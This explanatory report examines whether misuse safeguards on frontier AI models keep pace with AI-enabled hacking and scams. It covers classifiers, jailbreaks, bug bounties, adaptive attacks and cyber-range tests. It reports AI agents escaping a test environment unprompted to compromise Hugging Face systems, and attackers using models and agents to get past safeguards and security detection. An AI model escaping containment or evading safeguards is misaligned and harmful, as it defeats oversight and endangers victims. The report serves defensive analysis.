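# Can safeguards against AI misuse keep pace with AI-enabled scams and malware?

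## What are misuse safeguards, and what would it mean for them to keep pace?

A misuse safeguard is any measure an AI developer uses to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. These are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Those skills are useful both to a bank's security team and to criminals who want to rob the bank's customers, and developers sell access to both, usually without knowing which group a user belongs to. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, the most common safeguards are training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring conversations to catch harmful answers before the user sees them.

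Developers stack several safeguards because each one fails some of the time. A diagram in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a harmful request gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The layers probably don't fail independently, since a request worded innocently enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too. If four layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were independent, one request in ten thousand would get past all four. The true figure is likely to be higher, and nobody can calculate it from the miss rates of single layers.

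### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, to help write a stealer, a program that collects the passwords saved on other people's computers.

Some safeguards act before the user types anything. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, includes training data filtering, in which a developer leaves dangerous material out of the text the model learns from. The remaining safeguards have to prevent misuse of whatever dangerous material the model still learns.

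Refusal training is the layer inside the model itself. Developers can train a model on examples of refusals, or have people or other AI systems rate its answers and adjust it towards the answers that rate well, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says Claude is trained to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content, so a blunt request for a stealer should be refused at this layer. The training also has to leave room for legitimate questions. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it wants its models to refuse clear abuse and stay as helpful as possible for teaching and defence, so a student who asks how to detect a stealer should get an answer. Google researchers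 call training the first line of defence in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but add that it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

That is why developers add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or the model's internal activity and block what looks harmful. Checking the answer as well as the request gives the developer a second chance to catch a harmful request that looked harmless when it came in. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a first check on Fable 5 screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier. If the system flags the stealer request, Fable 5 does not answer it. On most interfaces, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. The user then gets at most the help Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. OpenAI has described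 similar options for its own models: blocking the output, sending the request to a less capable model, or passing the case on for enforcement.

Developers have not all described the same layers of safeguards for the same requests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which lists safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. The framework mentions those filters in connection with weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Going by that wording, a request for ordinary data-stealing malware might face only the training and the standing instructions. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

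The next safeguards apply to a user's account. Anthropic's staff look for patterns of violations and can warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. OpenAI weighs severity and repeat behaviour, so a user who repeats the stealer request is more likely to face action than one who asks once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for its Astra model, also describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests. Developers can also loosen restrictions through vetted access, which lifts some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5's underlying model to a small group of cyber defenders as Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards off.

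The last safeguard is log review. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. One of its methods summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. For example, forty requests in a week to tidy up login pages, each for a different bank, would suggest that someone is building fake websites, even though a single such request would not. This review can't take back code the user already has, but the developer can use it to close the account and learn what the classifiers missed.

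### Where the line falls

The stealer is an easy case because few people have an honest reason to want one written. But much of computer security is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, a criminal and a tester hired by the company can use the same technique to break into its network. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four groups for Fable 5's classifiers. Building a stealer is prohibited use. Attacking a client's passwords during an authorised security test is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic also expects to block until it can better tell who is asking. Looking for flaws that other available tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and taking apart a captured stealer to see how it works is benign.

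These classifiers cover only some fraud. A deceptive email that delivers data-stealing malware falls under prohibited use, but a scam without malware is outside their scope. Anthropic says only that separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities and that it does not consider others harmful.

A classifier that cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. This leads to more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. For example, a classifier might treat a programmer's request for help fixing a bug in a login form as an attack. A wider margin blocks more requests of both kinds, so a figure for harmful requests blocked means little without the figure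 for harmless ones.

### Jailbreaks, uplift and open weights

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a fraudster might find an odd phrasing that makes a model write a fake bank letter it had just refused to write. If the same trick also produced ransomware and a plan for breaking into a company's network, it would be a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a minor kind, which gets past only the safety margin and so unlocks something that was probably harmless. A report that someone has "jailbroken" a model could refer to any of these.

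Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means testing safeguards by playing the attacker. For example, a company might pay a specialist to spend a week trying to get working malware out of its model and then report whatever succeeded. These tests can cover some or all of the safeguards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model without the classifiers that guard it in production, so they measure only refusal training. OpenAI also commissions end-to-end tests, where outside experts try to defeat all the defences together.

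How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous. A jailbroken model that could find it today would score zero for uplift, because every commercial scanner already detects it. Uplift is one of four factors in a draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for grading jailbreaks. The others are how many different attacks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily a criminal could get hold of it.

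Almost all of this depends on the model running on the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. If a scammer uses such a model on a rented server to write to victims, the developer sees no logs and has no account to close. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can switch off separate monitoring, that removing trained-in refusals is cheap, and that the developer cannot repair copies it no longer hosts.

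### Misuse, and agents that attack unprompted

Misuse begins with a person who wants to cause harm. Someone who tells an AI agent to "break into this company" has misused it, even if the agent does the rest of the work. Models also sometimes do harm that no user asked for. During internal security tests at OpenAI, with safeguards reduced to measure the models' full abilities, AI agents broke out of their contained environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. That was a failure of the models' behavior and containment rather than misuse.

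The Frontier Model Forum lists detection methods that work against both misuse and agents that go astray, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, discusses the two problems together for publicly released models. But when an agent goes astray during an innocent task, there is no harmful request to refuse, and banning the user would achieve nothing. Misuse safeguards are difficult for a different reason, because the person misusing the model can notice what failed and try again.

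### Three races

OpenAI has written that its responsibility requires "safeguards that keep pace with capability", but it did not give a test for whether they do. The phrase could mean at least three things, and a developer's safeguards could keep pace in one sense while falling behind in another.

In one sense, safeguards keep pace if they get harder to break as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute measures this by the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that yields answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. A test in OpenAI's system card gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if none of them produces unsafe help. If safeguards were keeping pace, the expert hours would rise from one generation of models to the next, for hacking and fraud as well as for biological weapons, where defences are among the heaviest.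 False positives would also have to stay tolerable, since a developer could always make jailbreaks harder to find by refusing every question about computer security.

If an already public jailbreak worked on a new model with much stronger hacking skills, that would be clear evidence of failure. Safeguards would arguably also be falling behind if the expert time needed to jailbreak each new model stayed the same, because attackers would gain more from each jailbreak. Ten hours of expert work is a lot for a phishing email but very little for a way into a bank. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around its safeguards, and its stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Expert hours are an imperfect measure, because a novice would need far longer to find a jailbreak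 but may need no time at all once an expert has published the technique.

Since some jailbreaks will always remain, keeping pace also depends on how quickly developers repair them. Anthropic says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks, with its partners' help, before criminals can use them. The evidence is mainly who found each jailbreak, how long the repair took, and whether anyone exploited it in the meantime. It would count in the developers' favour if they usually learned of serious jailbreaks from red teams or paid reporting schemes rather than from victims or criminal forums, and if repairs held when testers tried variations on the reported wording. A lack of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence either way, because criminals with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret. Log review is also limited, because Anthropic deletes the retained Fable 5 traffic after 30 days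 in almost all cases. Investigators who discover a slow campaign in its third month may find few records from the first.

The remaining race is between guarded models and unguarded ones. If criminals can get the same help from an open-weight model, safeguards elsewhere mostly inconvenience honest users. A lead over open-weight models can give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls this time an adaptation buffer, the interval between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and criminals getting it cheaply. Judging this race requires knowing how many months open-weight models will take to match a guarded model at a particular harmful task, and how many months defenders need to prepare for it. The safeguards would be succeeding if the lead stayed longer than the preparation time. A shrinking lead would count against them, as would a long lead that defenders didn't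 use.

The answer will differ from task to task. Criminals were using stealers well before language models could write code, so a guarded model's lead matters little there, and refusing to write a stealer mainly inconveniences people who could find one elsewhere. The lead matters far more for skills that few attackers have yet, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

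## How good are AI models at hacking, and what are criminals doing with them?

In tests, the best AI models of 2026 can break into a well-defended company network without human help. But most of the real attacks that investigators have described relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and careless setups, which attackers exploited faster than before, often with weaker models. Researchers can test a model against a simulated network as often as they like, but to learn what criminals are doing, they have to rely on victims, security agencies and AI developers' logs.

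### What "expert-level" means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on narrow hacking tasks, graded by the experience a person would need to do them. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with less than a year in the field, and expert-level tasks typically call for more than ten years. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 tasks in four tiers, covering skills such as taking a program apart to see how it works, attacking websites and defeating encryption. A model that passes an expert-level task has done one thing that usually takes a veteran, but these tasks don't test whether it can string many such things together over days, as a veteran's job requires.

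Models improved quickly on these tasks even before 2026. They completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks. AISI tracked the length of task that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long experts thought a human would need. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the pace may have been faster.

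When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model could complete any. In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so two companies had reached about the same level. The Decoder reported that both models did too well for AISI's tests to measure their abilities much further, and that they were so far above the earlier trend that forecasting had become unreliable.

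### From single tasks to whole networks

A real break-in takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. Testers therefore also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. An attacker who had a 96% chance of success at each step and could not retry would complete all 32 only about a quarter of the time.

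Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's other range at the time, which simulates an industrial control system. Both ranges were fairly easy targets because each contained a route that AISI had planted for the attacker to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

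AISI meant its next big range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, and nobody planted a way in. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for office work, administration and research, and with protections that a careful company would use, such as a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI gave the models only that goal.

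OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs, and its GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would still pass all 12 about one time in fifteen. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

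The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model use, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, probably less than a security consultant would charge for one hour. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

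The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the break-in. In a real bank's network, an intruder who needs 15 hours could be noticed long before finishing. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

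AISI also intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside, but a mistake in the router's setup let them skip that stage. The range therefore did not test the whole attack, though the models still had to get through the protected systems inside, which were the larger part of the challenge.

Zero Energy also differed from a real company in ways that probably made the task harder. It had no employees to trick and none of the old software and forgotten servers found on most real networks. AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve the models' results, but it did not directly measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

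### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". In August 2026 it said it could not rule out "Critical" for the upcoming Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

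ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The original score therefore overstated Astra's skill with fresh flaws, although 39% is still worrying for software that so many people use. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

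The expert-led tests are more directly relevant to OpenAI's definition. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks. In one, opening a single file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer. In another, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The tests used a version of Astra with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, so the results show the capabilities that safeguards have to contain rather than what ordinary users can do with Astra.

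An outside test by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, had less dramatic results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. The evasion result matters for interpreting Zero Energy, because nobody there was watching for an intruder.

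OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets and different ideas of "hardened". The framework's wording also leaves room for judgement, with phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero Energy later strengthened OpenAI's case, since the models received only a general goal and worked out for themselves how to get through a defended network. AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The rating describes the models' abilities and requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. It does not mean that anyone has used Astra to cause harm on that scale.

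### How attackers used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed public source on what attackers do with models. It describes scams, propaganda, surveillance and hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to what the typical misuser does. For the hacking cases, it tried to judge uplift, meaning how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

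One French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, ran the smallest operation. In spring 2026, this person targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The month-long campaign used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude and bill the customer's account. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. AI agents also scouted targets and reviewed code.

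The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, as well as students' application files, some of which belonged to children. The hacktivist then built a search engine where people linked to the targeted political movement could be looked up by name, and filled it with tens of millions of records from this and earlier breaches. Anthropic judged that AI had let one person run a campaign that would previously have needed a team.

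The clearest criminal case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all the work. In a separate attack, the criminals went from a stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

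These criminals often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and left the details to it. They may not have understood the networks they were stealing from. Gangs stole and sold data long before language models existed, so Claude mainly helped them work faster and handle a wider variety of systems, because they could ask it about unfamiliar systems instead of finding a specialist for each one.

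The third case involved a group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI to research targets, send deceptive emails, run parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had started detecting the group's malware and, if so, reworked it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally gain time when they can detect an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to build new ones. Anthropic thinks AI could take away much of that time, "at least in theory".

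Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but some of the flaws were new. These included the hacktivist's and those found by a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock, mainly in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in its own lab. OpenAI's "Critical" rating covers this kind of skill, though it sets a much higher bar. The group was getting some of that skill from models below Anthropic's top tier.

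All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The only misuse of either that it reports is one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic points to the safeguards on these models, which it says greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Limited availability may also be part of the explanation. Fable 5 came out in June, so criminals had at most three months with it before the period ended, and few people had access to Mythos 5.

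The cases are less reassuring about the safeguards on the other models. Claude helped with real break-ins, in some cases for weeks, and the attackers already had the data by the time Anthropic shut the operations down.

It is harder to say how much difference Claude made. Anthropic compares each attack with what the attacker could have done without any AI, but a criminal who lost access to Claude could have switched to another model, so Claude itself probably added less than AI as a whole did. Nobody can rerun the hacktivist's campaign without AI, so the comparison also depends on what investigators think such work used to require.

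Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate AI rather than for their technical skill. But the sample includes only users Anthropic caught, so it probably underrepresents careful ones.

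### What security agencies are seeing

For much of 2026, officials warned of a wave of AI-driven attacks that had not yet arrived. Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, partly because AI was helping to find them, but by late September attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

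Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model run hacking tools largely by itself. Developers originally made these frameworks so that companies could test their own defences. The one drawing most attention was Artex. Attackers were pairing such frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

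The NCSC did not think AI had given attackers new kinds of attack. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. AI did make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. For example, an agent can try every way into a network, learn from each failure and carry on overnight, so it can find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

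The NCSC's two November statements could both be true. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into the same number with AI agents, AI-assisted attacks rise by ten a month and the total stays the same. The "marked rise" could reflect more attacks, existing attackers changing their tools, or both.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, with targets including government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. (A Trump administration order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI did not say which US agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure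 Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave figures that can be compared with last year's.

None of these accounts describes an attacker doing to a hardened network what Astra did to Zero Energy. The agencies report what attackers can do with the models they have, mostly against organisations that left a way in. The test suggests what they could do with one of the strongest models, with its safeguards off, against a target nobody was monitoring. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", even though the harm has yet to match the test. One reason to prepare early is that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers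 do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects this imbalance to produce more attacks while automated defences catch up.

### Why AI's share of attacks is hard to measure

Most people who investigate an attack see only part of it. The victim can see someone trying passwords on its network but can't see any prompts the attacker gave an AI model. An AI developer can read the prompts sent to its own model but may not find out whether the attack worked, and it has no logs of an open-weight model run elsewhere. Stolen API keys also make attackers harder to identify, because their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

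Investigators therefore must infer the use of AI from the attacker's behavior. The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as common signs. But an ordinary script can also be fast, and human supervision can slow an AI agent enough to hide it. Artex sometimes leaves its name in the traffic, which is a more specific sign, but the FBI warns that attackers may alter such labels.

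Counting tools instead of attacks is also unreliable. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. All but 831 of them first appeared after the project was taken down from GitHub, which hosted its code, so the takedown did not stop its spread. But some of those panels belong to researchers and to companies testing their own security. One criminal could also run several panels, and the count would miss careful criminals, who would not leave a panel exposed.

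There is also no agreed threshold for calling an attack "AI-assisted". The label could cover both a thief who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email and a gang whose AI agents ran the whole break-in. Sorting attacks by how much the AI did would help, but it would not show how much harm the AI caused. Anthropic found that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its report.

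Public warnings can also change how many AI-enabled attacks are recorded. A company that has just read about Artex may look for signs of AI in an incident that in the spring it would have recorded as ordinary hacking. People may also suspect an attack where there was none. Skinner notes that a run of outages hit Microsoft platforms and US government agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical problems.

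The AI-enabled attacks that investigators recognise are probably the clumsier ones. According to the NCSC, current frameworks generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect, but future ones may be stealthier. If so, the number of attacks that investigators attribute to AI could fall while the real number rises.

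## Why does testing before release miss bugs and new kinds of misuse?

Testers can find only the failures they look for, and they have less time to look than criminals will have after release. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026, are a useful example because the company published detailed results, and most were good.

### The tests of Fable 5

Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, including exploiting software flaws, building ransomware and taking over a target system. It picked tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so when Fable 5 failed one, the safeguards were probably the reason rather than a lack of skill.

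For the biggest test, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty with the company Gray Swan, paying outsiders for the flaws they found. By 5 June participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. The safeguards were not identical, because the first of the two classifiers reads the model's internal activity and Anthropic has to train it separately for each model. In a smaller, private bounty on Fable 5, all 2,000 submissions failed.

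Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. They also seem to have averaged only 36 seconds per attempt (1,000 hours over 100,000 attempts), so many attempts were probably small changes to the previous one.

In an internal test without either restriction, Anthropic had a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse harmful requests attack Fable 5 for up to 400 turns per task, and let it rewind or start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. The attacking model succeeded on 5.4% of tasks, compared with 56.6% when the target was Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* (rounded to 5% and 57% in the system card).

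Anthropic calls the tasks "mostly simple", sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, and says it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. A long attack probably gives the classifiers more chances to flag it. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, without trying to evade the safeguards. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so an attacker could finish a short task before being flagged.

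Outside experts made more progress. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. AISI was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, again on Opus 4.8, and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware and failed.

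Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI tested them before launch for only about that long, so the tests couldn't show what a good team might achieve in a month.

### What zero successes can rule out

A safeguard that blocks every attempt in testing can still let some through after release. Suppose each attempt has the same small chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 3 in 100,000, then 100,000 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 is roughly 0.05. So if 100,000 test attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3 in 100,000. In general, zero successes in *n* attempts are compatible, at that confidence level, with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

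The private bounty had far fewer attempts, so it allows a much higher rate:

| Test | Attempts | Successes | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, universal jailbreaks | 100,000 | 0 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Public bounty, single-task jailbreaks | 100,000 | 2 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 63 |
| Private bounty on Fable 5, any jailbreak | 2,000 | 0 | 150 in 100,000 | 1,500 |

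The true rates could be far lower than these limits, or zero. But for a universal jailbreak, the rate per attempt matters less than whether anyone ever finds one, because the finder can reuse it or sell it.

Developers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, someone who sends it once will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the requests differ, and request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

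Most of the risk often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of a harmful answer rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so they could use a small test to forecast the risk from many more users' requests. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a developer whose small test had found no failures could still learn of a risk from such a forecast. The method assumes that users' requests resemble the testers' and that nobody changes tactics after a refusal.

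### Attackers who learn from refusals

A real attacker uses each refusal to adjust the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent and the 3/*n* limit does not hold.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared fixed and adaptive attacks using 7,826 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm. A jailbreak counted only if at least two of three other AI models judged the answer harmful. Fixed attacks, which altered each request in a set way, succeeded against Fable 5 in 21 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%). An attacking model that could revise its prompts in response to refusals succeeded on 477 of the 7,826 requests (6.1%).

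The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Franco tried six fixed attacks on each request and one adaptive attack could include several prompts. Counting requests is fairer. The fixed attacks worked on at most 21 of the 7,826 requests, or 0.27%, so the adaptive attacks still succeeded more than twenty times as often. A developer who had run only the fixed attacks would have seen hardly any successful attacks in nearly 47,000 attempts and would have badly underestimated the risk.

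Fable 5 resisted misuse for hacking much better than misuse for some other harms. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 0.4% of cybersecurity requests but 13.7% of child safety requests. The cybersecurity rate for Opus 4.8 was 11.4%. Fable 5's low rate fits with Anthropic's decision to build new classifiers for hacking. Franco notes that the tests left out some protections that finished products have, such as monitoring, which would lower the real rates.

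Bounty participants also learn from refusals, so hours may be a better measure of their effort than attempts. If they had a constant chance of finding a universal jailbreak in each hour, 1,000 hours without one would still be compatible with an average of one every 330 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 330 hours within a week. In practice, the chance rises once a team has a partial jailbreak to build on, as AISI did. But criminals risk losing their accounts when the classifiers catch them, so a long series of failures hurts them more than it hurts a bounty participant.

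### Harms that nobody listed

Developers have to decide before release what a classifier should block and what testers should try to get past it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the set of harmful intentions as "unknowable in advance", so nobody can give a monitor a full list of them.

Anthropic's tests covered exploits, malware and break-ins. Its cyber classifiers also cover attacks on the internet's backbone, but not scams without malware or general financial and cryptocurrency crime. A hundred thousand failed attempts to get help with hacking don't show whether the model would help with a romance scam.

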